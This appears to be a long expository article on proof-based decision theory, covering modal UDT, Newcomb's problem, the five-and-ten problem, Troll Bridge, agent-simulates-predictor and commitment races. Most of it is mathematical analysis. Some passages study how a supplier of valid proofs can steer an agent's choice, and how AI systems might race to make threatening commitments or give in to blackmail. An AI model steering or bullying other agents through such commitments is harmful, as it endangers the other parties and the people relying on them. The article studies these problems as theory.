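1. "If I take one box, I get 1,001,000." PA proves this only if it proves that the agent does not take one box. In that case, the agent takes one box.
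2. "If I take both boxes, I get 1,001,000." PA proves this only if it proves that the agent takes one box. In that case, the agent takes both.
3. "If I take one box, I get 1,000,000." PA proves this, so the agent takes one box if it gets this far.

Its formula is therefore p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p. One can solve it with the numbered worlds used earlier for matches between modal agents, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower world.

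| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **□¬p** | true | false | false | false | false |
| **□p** | true | true | false | false | false |
| **Action** | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |

The agent still takes one box, but PA can no longer prove that it does. Neither can PA+1, because the agent takes both boxes at world 1. The proof requires PA+2. The first two checks have the same effect as Slepnev's first step, since a proof that the agent will not take some action would make it take that action. An impossible prize in the list of outcomes was enough to produce this behaviour.

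### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein proved a general theorem about when modal UDT succeeds. It covers *provably extensional* problems, in which PA proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor is provably extensional because U() uses only the answer that A() returns. A universe that paid a million only to programs whose code contained a certain comment would not be provably extensional.

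**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional problem in provability logic with finitely many actions and outcomes, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

For the proof, let φ state which outcome each action leads to. Suppose action i leads to the best outcome, j.

1. PA plus φ proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j", so the agent's search stops at this sentence if it has not stopped before.
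2. Suppose the search stops earlier, at a sentence that promises an outcome better than j. The agent acts on it, which makes the premise true. Since PA plus φ is sound, the agent gets the better outcome. But no agent can do better than j, so this is impossible.
3. The search can therefore stop earlier only at another action that also leads to j. Either way, the agent gets j.

This proof makes the theorem look rather empty, because φ gives the agent a complete list of the consequences of its actions. Fallenstein's follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, proves a stronger version without such a list. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does in the problem and what outcome it gets. Because the problem is extensional, modal UDT can then prove that it would get the same outcome by taking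 the same action. It takes that action unless it first finds one at least as good.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff also found that the extra axioms need not be about the particular problem. For every problem of this kind, some system in the sequence PA+1, PA+2, … is strong enough, though no single system in the sequence is strong enough for all of them.

### An "evil" problem for every agent

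To see why, suppose modal UDT with proofs in PA faces a universe designed to make it fail. The payoffs depend on modal UDT's own action in this very problem. Any agent that takes the same action gets 5, and any agent that takes the other action gets 10. The fixed-point theorem makes this self-reference possible, as it does for matches between modal agents.

Modal UDT necessarily gets 5, because it cannot act differently from itself. A trivial program that always takes the other action gets 10. The problem is still provably extensional, because modal UDT's action in it is a fixed mathematical fact, so each action leads to the same payoff for every agent. Fallenstein calls such problems "evil". The same construction works against any decision theory that can be written as a modal formula, so no such theory can do best in every extensional problem.

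Suppose the actions are 1 and 2. The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 gives it 10. It never gets 10 here, so such a proof would amount to a proof that it does not take action 1. It next looks for a proof that action 2 gives it 10, which would likewise amount to a proof that it does not take action 2. It then finds a proof that action 1 gives it 5. These are the same three checks as in Newcomb's problem with four amounts, with action 1 in place of taking one box, so the agent takes action 1. Action 2 would therefore have given it 10, but PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove that the agent takes action 1.

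Modal UDT with proofs in PA+2 can prove that action 2 yields 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 10, as the optimality theorem implies. But this stronger agent fails on its own evil problem, which requires a still stronger system. So the theorem guarantees that each problem has a suitable proof system, but not that one system works for every problem. This is a mild limitation, since the agent fails only because the problem requires a proof slightly beyond its system.

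The condition that problems be extensional is more restrictive. Consider two universes, each with a single prize. In the first, the agent gets the prize if PA *proves* that it takes action 1, and in the second, if PA proves that it takes action 2. Each universe can be won by a program that always takes the required action, but no modal decision theory wins in both. Every boxed sentence is true at world 0, so the agent's formula gives the same action there in both universes, and in one of them that action is wrong. In that universe, the sentence that PA would have to prove is false at world 0, so its boxed version is false at every higher world and the agent does not get the prize. A predictor that relies on proofs can therefore be harder to deal with than one that runs the agent.

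### Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent, U() runs A() once for each player and returns the payoff from the table. If A() returns "cooperate", both copies cooperate and U() = 2. If A() returns "defect", both defect and U() = 1. Both implications follow directly from the code of U(), as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent cooperates.

Two FairBots also get 2 each, because each looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and Löb's theorem shows that there is one. The UDT agent proves only what would follow from each of its own actions, which doesn't require Löb's theorem, so it can cooperate before proving anything about what its opponent actually does. It also takes the payoffs into account, so the two copies would both defect if mutual defection gave each of them 4.

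Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* describes another program, which lies between these two designs. It cooperates if it proves that it will return the same value as its opponent. Let s be the sentence that two such programs return the same value. If there is a proof of s, both find it and cooperate, which makes s true. So □s → s is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is s. Like FairBot, this program has cooperation written into its rule, but it looks for a link between the two choices. The opponent may use different code, a different proof system and a different limit on proof length.

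The UDT agent has more difficulty with opponents that are not copies of itself. Suppose modal UDT, with proofs in PA, plays FairBot. It considers the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, and for each payoff it tries cooperation before defection. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that modal UDT cooperates. The numbered worlds give:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
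| **Modal UDT** | C | D | D | C | Default action |
| **FairBot** | C | C | D | D | D |

Against FairBot, modal UDT finds no proof about any payoff and takes its default action, while FairBot defects. Modal UDT gets 1 if its default is to defect and 0 if its default is to cooperate. To prove that cooperating yields 2, it would have to prove "if I cooperate, FairBot cooperates", which means "if I cooperate, PA proves that I cooperate". PA does not prove this. FairBot's action depends on whether PA proves that the agent cooperates, not on the agent's action itself, so the game is not extensional and the optimality theorem does not apply.

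A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* considers different algorithms moderately difficult for this approach to handle, and unequal payoffs very difficult. If two players have different utility functions, neither can predict the other's choice from its own choice alone. The commenter adds that the known solutions for different algorithms work only because they favour one outcome in advance, as FairBot favours cooperation.

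### The causal theorist's reply

A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept every theorem in this section and still deny that taking one box is rational. The proofs show that a program which returns 1 gets a million, because the predictor runs the program and fills the box accordingly. The million is therefore a reward for being disposed to take one box. Someone choosing which program to put into U() should choose one with this disposition, and CDT agrees, because the choice of program causes the prediction. But once the opaque box has been filled or left empty, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one.

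Nesov gives a version of the universe program that can express this view. It receives the agent's final action as a parameter, while the predictor runs a separate program. A causal agent varies the parameter and holds the prediction fixed. It finds that taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more, so it takes both and gets 1,000. Nesov regards this as a bias, because the outcome depends just as much on the prediction as on the parameter. The causal theorist will answer that the agent can still affect only the parameter. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the standard way to make the causal view exact, which is to represent the situation as a causal graph and intervene on the agent's action.

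The causal theorist can also question what the agent has proved. Since the agent takes one box, "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" is true only because its premise is false, and it would be just as true with any other number in place of 1,000. The agent settles on 1,000 because that is the number it can prove. What it can prove depends on the proof system, and is not obviously what it would have received by taking both boxes. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post similarly says that the argument justifies the proof about the action the agent takes, but gives the proofs about other actions no clear meaning outside the algorithm.

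The usual defence is that the causal theorist's alternative cannot happen. To get 1,001,000, the agent would have to return 1 when the predictor runs it and 2 when it chooses, and no deterministic program without input can do this. But any account of what an agent could have done must suppose something that did not happen. The causal theorist supposes that the physical act changes while the earlier prediction stays the same, and does not claim that one program could have two outputs. In a 2018 critique of functional decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why its supporters describe the supposition as a mathematical falsehood at all.

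As Neal argued, even CDT can recommend one box to an agent that might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose a causal agent gives probability q to being the simulation and cares about the final payout. If it is the simulation, returning 1 adds 1,000,000 to the payout. If it is the real agent, returning 1 reduces the payout by 1,000. One box is better whenever 1,000,000q > 1,000(1 − q), which is true for any q above about 0.1%. This argument fails if the predictor reaches the same answer without running anything that the agent could mistake for itself, as Nesov's P() might. The proof-based agent still takes one box in that case if it can prove that P() = A(), so such predictors are a better test of the disagreement.

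The problem is extensional, and in that technical sense fair, because U() pays a million to every program that returns 1, whatever the reason. One might also object on these grounds that U() does not reward a disposition. But this kind of fairness does not answer the causal theorist, who complains that the prediction and the choice are different events, while U() uses the same returned value for both.

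The theorems are more relevant to someone deciding what kind of agent to build. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) studies decision theory for this purpose, seeking an ideal procedure that artificial systems could approximate. A designer who expects predictors to run the agent's code has good reason to build an agent that takes one box. A causal decision theorist can agree with this and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

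## The five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge: proofs that mislead the agent

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Nobody predicts its choice and no opponent reads its code, so it should take the ten. But one natural design for a proof-searching agent takes the five, because the agent finds a valid proof of "if I take the ten, I get nothing". This *five-and-ten problem* is the simplest case of an agent misled by a spurious proof, which is a proof whose conclusion is true only because the agent does not take the action in question.

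### An agent that takes the smaller bill

In the version given by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, the universe program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs about both actions at once:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    if PA proves "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
       for some x > y in {0, 5, 10}:
        return 5
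    return 10
```

We would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten by default. Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent's search succeeds and it takes the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
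4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. Therefore PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
6. The agent finds a proof of φ and takes the five.

PA has made no mistake here. The sentence φ is true, and it is true because the agent takes the five.

The same argument shows that two FairBots cooperate. An agent that takes the ten gets 10, so φ is true exactly when the agent takes the five. The rule "take the five if PA proves φ" is therefore equivalent to "take the five if PA proves that I take the five". With p for "the agent takes the five", this is p ↔ □p, the equation for FairBot's match with itself, and its solution is that p is true. FairBot's programmer chose cooperation as the action that follows a proof, but here that action is the worse one.

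If the agent instead took the ten after finding a proof that the ten was better, and the five by default, the same argument would make it take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly in this respect in their example. A fairer agent would take whichever action it proved to be better, and its choice might then depend on which proofs it found first.

### The order of the search

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that treats both actions alike. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities until it reaches a u for which PA proves "if I do this, I get u", and records u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. It uses a halting oracle to determine which sentences have proofs.

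Suppose that the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the ten. PA then proves every sentence that begins "if I take the ten", so the agent records 0 for the ten.
2. It records 5 for the five, which PA can prove from the universe's code.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
4. So PA proves "if PA proves that I do not take the ten, then I do not take it". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

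This argument assumes that whenever PA proves both "if I take the ten, I get 0" and "if I take the ten, I get 10", the agent finds the proof of the first statement before the proof of the second. It also assumes that PA can prove this about the agent. If the list for the ten began with 10, the agent would always record 10 for it and take the ten.

An agent might instead look at short proofs first. In this simple universe it would probably take the ten, because the natural proofs are very short. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can fail. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A natural proof has to follow the whole calculation, so a spurious proof that ignores it may be shorter. If the calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead, the agent may still take the five, which is then the right choice, but for the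 same spurious reason.

Slepnev's main example is an agent that receives its proof from another program, Q. Action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields 10. The agent checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u and all alternatives yield at most u, the agent takes that action. Let X be the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X. If one exists, Q finds it and passes it on, and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets 5. Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Whoever chooses which valid proofs the agent receives can therefore influence what it does.

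### What "if I took the ten" means

The agent needs to know what it would get by taking the ten, but in PA "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is a *material conditional*, which means only that either A() is not 10 or U() is 0.

As in Newcomb's problem, the difference does no harm for the action the agent takes. But a spuriously low number can lead the agent to reject an action, and the agent then never gets the experience that would correct the number. Demski and Garrabrant stress that in the proof-based case, more thinking doesn't correct the error either.

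Replacing proofs with probabilities does not solve the problem. To calculate the expected utility of taking the ten, the agent has to divide by the probability that it takes the ten. If it knows that it won't, this probability is 0 and the result is undefined. Some uncertainty about its own hardware would make the result defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it should expect to be damaged and to suffer the consequences. It may keep going left for this reason alone, without having learned where the right path leads.

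People can also make absurd predictions about actions they will not take. Someone who is sure to take the ten might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This does no harm because the prediction is about the worse option, but the formal agent can make an absurd prediction about the better one.

### Three repairs

The halting-oracle agent takes any action that it can prove it will not take, which is called "playing chicken with the universe." If PA is sound, this rules out the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

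Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is hard to carry over to probabilities, since the obvious version, taking any action that has probability 0, may only make that probability infinitesimal.

**Searching from the top.** The agent can instead start from the best outcome, as modal UDT does. It begins each list with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any number. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take an action that PA had ruled out.

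Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best action if the designer knows only which actions and utilities are possible. The proof assumes that for every possible utility, a higher one is also possible. With only a few possible utilities and a suitable rule for breaking ties, some other orders also work.

Both repairs work only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the search from the top to another program, which always chooses Low. The options High, Medium and Low give 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never chooses Medium, so it also proves "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3", and the search may return Medium as the program's best option. Self-reference keeps PA from ruling out the agent's own actions, but it doesn't make the conditional describe what would happen if an action were taken.

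**Comparing proof lengths.** A spurious proof typically shows that the agent does not take an action and then concludes that anything follows from taking it. So one might trust a proof of "if I do a, I get u" if it is much shorter than any proof that the agent does not do a. Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture along these lines.

*a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA has a short proof of "if I take action 1, I get 0", but if PA is consistent, it has no proof that the agent does not take action 1. The length test therefore accepts that action 1 yields 0, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would have yielded 10. The same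 structure, with a story added, became Troll Bridge.

### Troll Bridge

In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent would like to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's own logic is inconsistent. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The payoffs are:

- **Cross, and PA is consistent:** 10.
- **Cross, and PA is inconsistent:** −10.
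- **Stay:** 0.

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Staying provably yields 0, so in the simplest version the agent crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10" and otherwise stays. Let β be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose PA proves β, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only after finding a proof of "if I cross, I get 10". So PA proves both that crossing yields −10 and that it yields 10, and therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
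3. PA can also confirm that the agent found its proof and crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses and that it does not, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. From the supposition that PA proves β, it follows that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. So PA ⊢ □β → β.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ β.

If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays and gets 0.

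Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter correctly objected that this step is invalid in general. The derivation above avoids the problem by including the crossing in β, so no assumption is still in force when it applies Löb's theorem.

The numbered worlds used earlier for modal agents show the same result.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
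|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Agent** | Crosses | Stays | Stays |
| **Payoff** | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses only at world 0, where the bridge explodes, so "if I cross, I get −10" is true at every world and PA proves it. PA does not prove that the agent stays, because the agent crosses at world 0.

All three repairs fail on Troll Bridge. An agent that plays chicken has one more possible reason to cross, a proof that it will not. Crossing for this reason would also mean that PA is inconsistent, so the derivation still works. An agent that searches from the top also stays. The length test accepts β because β has a short proof and PA has no proof that the agent stays.

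A program that always crosses gets 10, and so does an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1, because PA+1 proves that the bridge is safe. But a troll who checks the consistency of PA+1 keeps this agent from crossing too. In this respect, Troll Bridge resembles the "evil" problems that defeat modal UDT.

### Agents that weigh risks

*Troll Bridge* objects that the agent becomes certain of an explosion when it should at most be unsure. The paper does not count staying itself as a mistake, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better. If it assigns the explosion a probability of q, crossing is worth 10 − 20q, so it should cross whenever q is below one half.

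Demski argues that the agent still stays off the bridge. His agent assigns probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes. If crossing has probability 0, it crosses, and if staying has probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if the two are equal. Taking an action because it has probability 0 is the probabilistic form of playing chicken, and the troll now blows up the bridge if this rule makes the agent cross.

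Suppose the agent's logic proves β. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is −10, which is worse than staying. So the agent can cross only if crossing had probability 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that β is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode, however safe it looked before. It would stay even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain it won't get the 10.

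Demski extends the argument to agents that sometimes cross at random in order to learn. The troll treats random exploration as another dumb reason, so the argument works as before. He also claims that it applies to agents using *logical induction*. As Levine explains, this method prices unproved sentences like stocks, so that no trader with limited computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. According to Demski, who omits the details, such an agent might cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again. When a commenter objected that an agent with limited resources may not have found the proof, Demski replied that the bounded version of Löb's theorem should suffice under some further assumptions. His argument is therefore weaker for these agents than for the ideal reasoner, for which he gives a full proof.

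A learning agent that does no logical reasoning can cross if it starts out optimistic enough. It expects to do well, so it crosses. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the payoff of 10 confirms the agent's expectation.

### Is the agent wrong to stay?

One reader thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so that its logic is consistent. But only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode. Demski answered that an agent should not judge a move by what making it would reveal about the agent's sanity. Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player would be wrong to reject the plan on the grounds that only bad players endanger their queens, and that a bad player would fail to complete the checkmate.

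After further discussion, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be good evidence of more dumb moves to come. He still objected to the circular case, in which the move looks dumb only because of the dumb moves expected after it. He also granted that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane by this standard, and based his argument on the probabilistic agent, which could cross the bridge as a calculated risk.

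Another objection is that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent, since the derivation fails if the proof-based agent crosses by default when it proves nothing useful. Demski replies by changing the troll so that it also punishes crossing by default. He redesigns the troll for each agent, which may seem unfair, because he wants it to punish a reason for crossing that the decision theory's own supporters would call bad. He does not intend it as a neutral test. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory deny that the agent's reason is bad, and say that the agent is right to treat PA's consistency as something its action can control. Demski considers this the crux of the dispute.

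The agent here resembles an evidential decision theorist who gives up smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. Both treat their own action as an observation and ask what else must be true. One commenter argued that an onlooker should reason this way, since anyone who saw this agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent, but that the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause. That answer solves Troll Bridge, but an agent that follows a purely causal rule also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

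Another commenter suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. Demski replied that somebody would have to explain how the agent knows when to stop. The proof is short, and an agent that stops early enough to miss it may not have thought long enough to form sensible expectations about anything.

### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to supply

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein say a theory of such claims would have to explain which laws of logic the supposition violates and how the violation affects other algorithms. It would also have to specify which programs have options at all. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent that could have chosen "High".

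The examples in this section add more specific requirements. The theory should assign a value of 10 to taking the ten, even when the agent knows it will take the five, so that the agent doesn't have to be kept from knowing its own choice. It should let an agent cross the troll's bridge when the risk is small. It should still connect the agent's choice to a predictor that runs the same code, since that connection is why the proof-based agent takes one box.

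Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory theory exists, or even that the questions are meaningful. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether the "correct" answers come from the way we describe decision problems. Someone who describes the five-and-ten problem and then tries out different agents has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, and that separation supplies most of the answer. An agent inside the universe cannot observe it. But people do manage to take the ten, so how they do it still needs an explanation.

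In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski proposes that agents learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. An agent's expectation for an action must match what happens when it takes that action, but need not otherwise follow from what the agent can prove. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could expect 10 from crossing this one, despite the proof of β.

A critic objected that such an agent holds an expectation that its own logic contradicts. Demski accepts this as necessary for crossing the bridge, since the Löbian proof keeps any agent whose expectations always follow provable implications from crossing. He thinks the five-and-ten problem is also evidence that provable implication is the wrong standard for expectations.

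The proposal depends on experience that the agent may not have. An agent that never takes the ten learns nothing about the result of taking it, so it would have to take each action occasionally at random. What it learns can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse it as an anomaly. If the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and would not hire the agent.

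## The agent that simulates its predictor

The predictors so far have run the proof-based agent's code or an equivalent program, and the agent could not work out the prediction without first settling its own choice. Suppose instead that the predictor searches only fairly short proofs about the agent, while the agent can search much longer ones. The agent can then calculate what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Gary Drescher described this situation, and Vladimir Slepnev posted a formal version on LessWrong in May 2011 as "Agent simulates predictor".

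### How the stronger reasoner loses

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a model in which the predictor searches all proofs of at most N characters in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The agent uses PA, but its search has no length limit. Like modal UDT, it looks first for proofs about the highest payoff, here $1,001,000, and acts on the first proof it finds.

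1. Suppose the box is full. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can reproduce it and prove that the box is full. PA therefore proves "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000", and the agent takes both.
2. Suppose the box is empty. PA can prove this too, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on such a proof and the empty box would make it false. The agent takes both.
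3. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC can carry out steps 1 and 2 in a proof whose length grows only like log N. If N is large, the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, while a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 because the predictor can prove in a few lines that it will do so.

The predictor doesn't have to follow the agent's long search, because it can tell from a short general argument how that search will end. Changing what the predictor looks for doesn't help the agent either. By step 1, the agent takes both boxes whenever the box is full, so a predictor that uses a sound system can never prove that the agent takes one box.

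Under both CDT and EDT, an agent that has calculated that the box is empty should take both boxes, since taking only that box would yield nothing. A commenter on the post adds that PA does not prove the predictor's system consistent, so the agent is arguably right not to trust the prediction. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves "if I take one box, I get $0" and does not prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

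The outcome changes if the two sides exchange proof systems and search limits. The agent now searches ZFC proofs of at most N characters, while the predictor searches all proofs in PA. The agent can no longer reproduce the predictor's search, but ZFC has a short proof that the predictor will be right about whatever the agent does. The agent therefore proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and takes one box. It does better because it can prove that the prediction is correct without being able to compute the prediction. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, reproduces the two-boxing result with more powerful oracles, so the failure does not depend on the details of the length limit.

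### Choosing a policy before calculating

One remedy is to choose a policy at the outset and keep to it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer will release a computer virus only if confident that the agent will pay $100 million to disarm it. If the agent does not pay, the virus costs each of them at least $150 million. An agent that decides after the virus is out will pay, so the blackmailer releases it. If the agent instead compares whole policies at the outset, it will choose to refuse, and the blackmailer will never release the virus.

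The blackmailed agent observes the virus, whereas the agent in Slepnev's problem learns what is in the box only by calculating. To use the same remedy, Slepnev's agent has to treat the result of its calculation as an observation and adopt a policy such as "take one box, whatever I calculate". It also has to evaluate this policy while it is still uncertain about the prediction.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2017) suggests leaving the choice to an early stage of a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns prices to unproved sentences. The prices at that stage do not yet reflect what the predictor does, and Demski says this ignorance lets the reasoner believe in the correlation it needs between policy and prediction. Suppose the prices imply a 90% chance that the prediction will match the policy. Taking one box is then worth $900,000, and taking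 both is worth $101,000. Later in the calculation, the agent becomes certain of the box's contents, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one.

If the stage is too early, though, the prices are chaotic, and the reasoner may not yet understand that a predictor exists. If it is too late, the reasoner already knows the answer. The post leaves open whether there is a principled stage in between. *Predictable Exploration* says the agent should decide at the earliest stage where it can sensibly do so, but acknowledges that what "sensibly" should mean is unclear.

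"Before" has to refer to the order of steps in the agent's own calculation rather than to clock time, because the predictor may have filled the box long before the agent starts to think. The agent could choose its policy and then work out the contents of the box, or the reverse, and no new information would arrive from outside between the two steps, so the designer decides the order. The designer also has to make the early stage simple enough for the predictor to prove what that stage will choose, or the box will stay empty even if the agent later takes one box.

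Soares and Fallenstein give another reason why a date is not enough. Suppose a causal agent commits on Monday to refuse blackmail. This protects it from predictions that the commitment can influence. But a blackmailer may have copied the agent's original code on Sunday and used that copy to predict whether the agent will commit. By causal reasoning, Monday's decision has no effect on what the copy does, so the agent has no reason to commit. Choosing a policy helps here only if the agent also treats its decision and the copy's as one decision.

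### Limiting the search

The agent could also stop its search before it can calculate the contents of the box, but that alone does not earn it the million. It still needs a reason to expect that the prediction will match its choice. In the successful model above, a stronger proof system provided that reason.

The right limit also depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if it has not finished by then. The predictor's code has to specify N, and so does any proof about how the predictor will behave. If N has no description shorter than its binary digits, such a proof contains more than log₂ N bits. An agent that tries every text up to that length needs more than N steps, so it finishes too late. If N is huge but has a short description, as a tower of powers of ten does, there may be a short proof that the agent can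 find in time.

A program that returns "one box" avoids all these difficulties, but it would also take only the opaque box if that box were always empty.

### Two drivers in Chicken

The same disadvantage appears in games. Soares and Fallenstein retell an example of Slepnev's in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person, who has heard that it is an excellent predictor and so writes 9. Because the agent is the better predictor, it foresees this and writes 1, and the person wins $9.

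Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. With payoffs in the same range as before:

| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who predicts that the other will go straight does best by yielding, and gets 1 while the other gets 3. A program that always goes straight therefore beats a program that simulates its opponent and makes the best reply. When two programs that always go straight meet, both get 0.

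Suppose a player choosing between these two programs thinks the opponent has submitted the firm one with probability q, and that two simulating programs get 2 each on average. The firm program then earns an average of 3(1 − q) and the simulating program earns q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q, so the firm program does better whenever q is below one half. If everyone reasons this way, the population settles at half firm programs, a quarter of all matches end in a crash, and the average payoff is 1.5 instead of 2.

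### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises from this game. He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to credible threats themselves. Each such agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. As in Slepnev's problem, "first" and "later" refer to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its choices, not to clock time.

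An agent that commits early knows little when it does. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the prize grow. Both would do well to continue for a long time, but each gains by stopping just before the other does. Similarly, two agents in a commitment race would both benefit from more thought, but each has an incentive to cut its own thinking short.

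This makes policy selection a less attractive remedy than it was in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that fixes its policy early gains a million dollars and harms nobody. In Chicken, two agents that both commit early to going straight will crash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so agents that become updateless as soon as they can are already in a commitment race.

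One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that software can bind itself by altering its own code, which makes drastic commitments easier and more credible, and that concern for reputation may restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people. He says he holds these strong claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

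*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could resist this kind of influence by committing itself before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that the solution keeps a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster. Refusing to look at the opponent also carries a risk in Chicken, where two drivers who both commit to going straight will crash.

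Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. The players would need some way to enforce the delay, and they might then compete over what to do when it ends.

A more promising reply is that giving in is also a policy, and it rewards firmness. Suppose a program yields to any opponent that provably yields, and goes straight with probability 1/3 against all others. An opponent that always goes straight now gets 2/3 × 3 = 2, the same as if both yielded. An opponent that can read the program therefore gains nothing by being firm. Against an opponent that is firm regardless, the program gets 2/3 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by yielding. The policy also relies on both players regarding 2 each as the fair outcome. The symmetry of the payoffs in Chicken suggests this, but many games have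 no such symmetry.

### Modal agents with more than two actions

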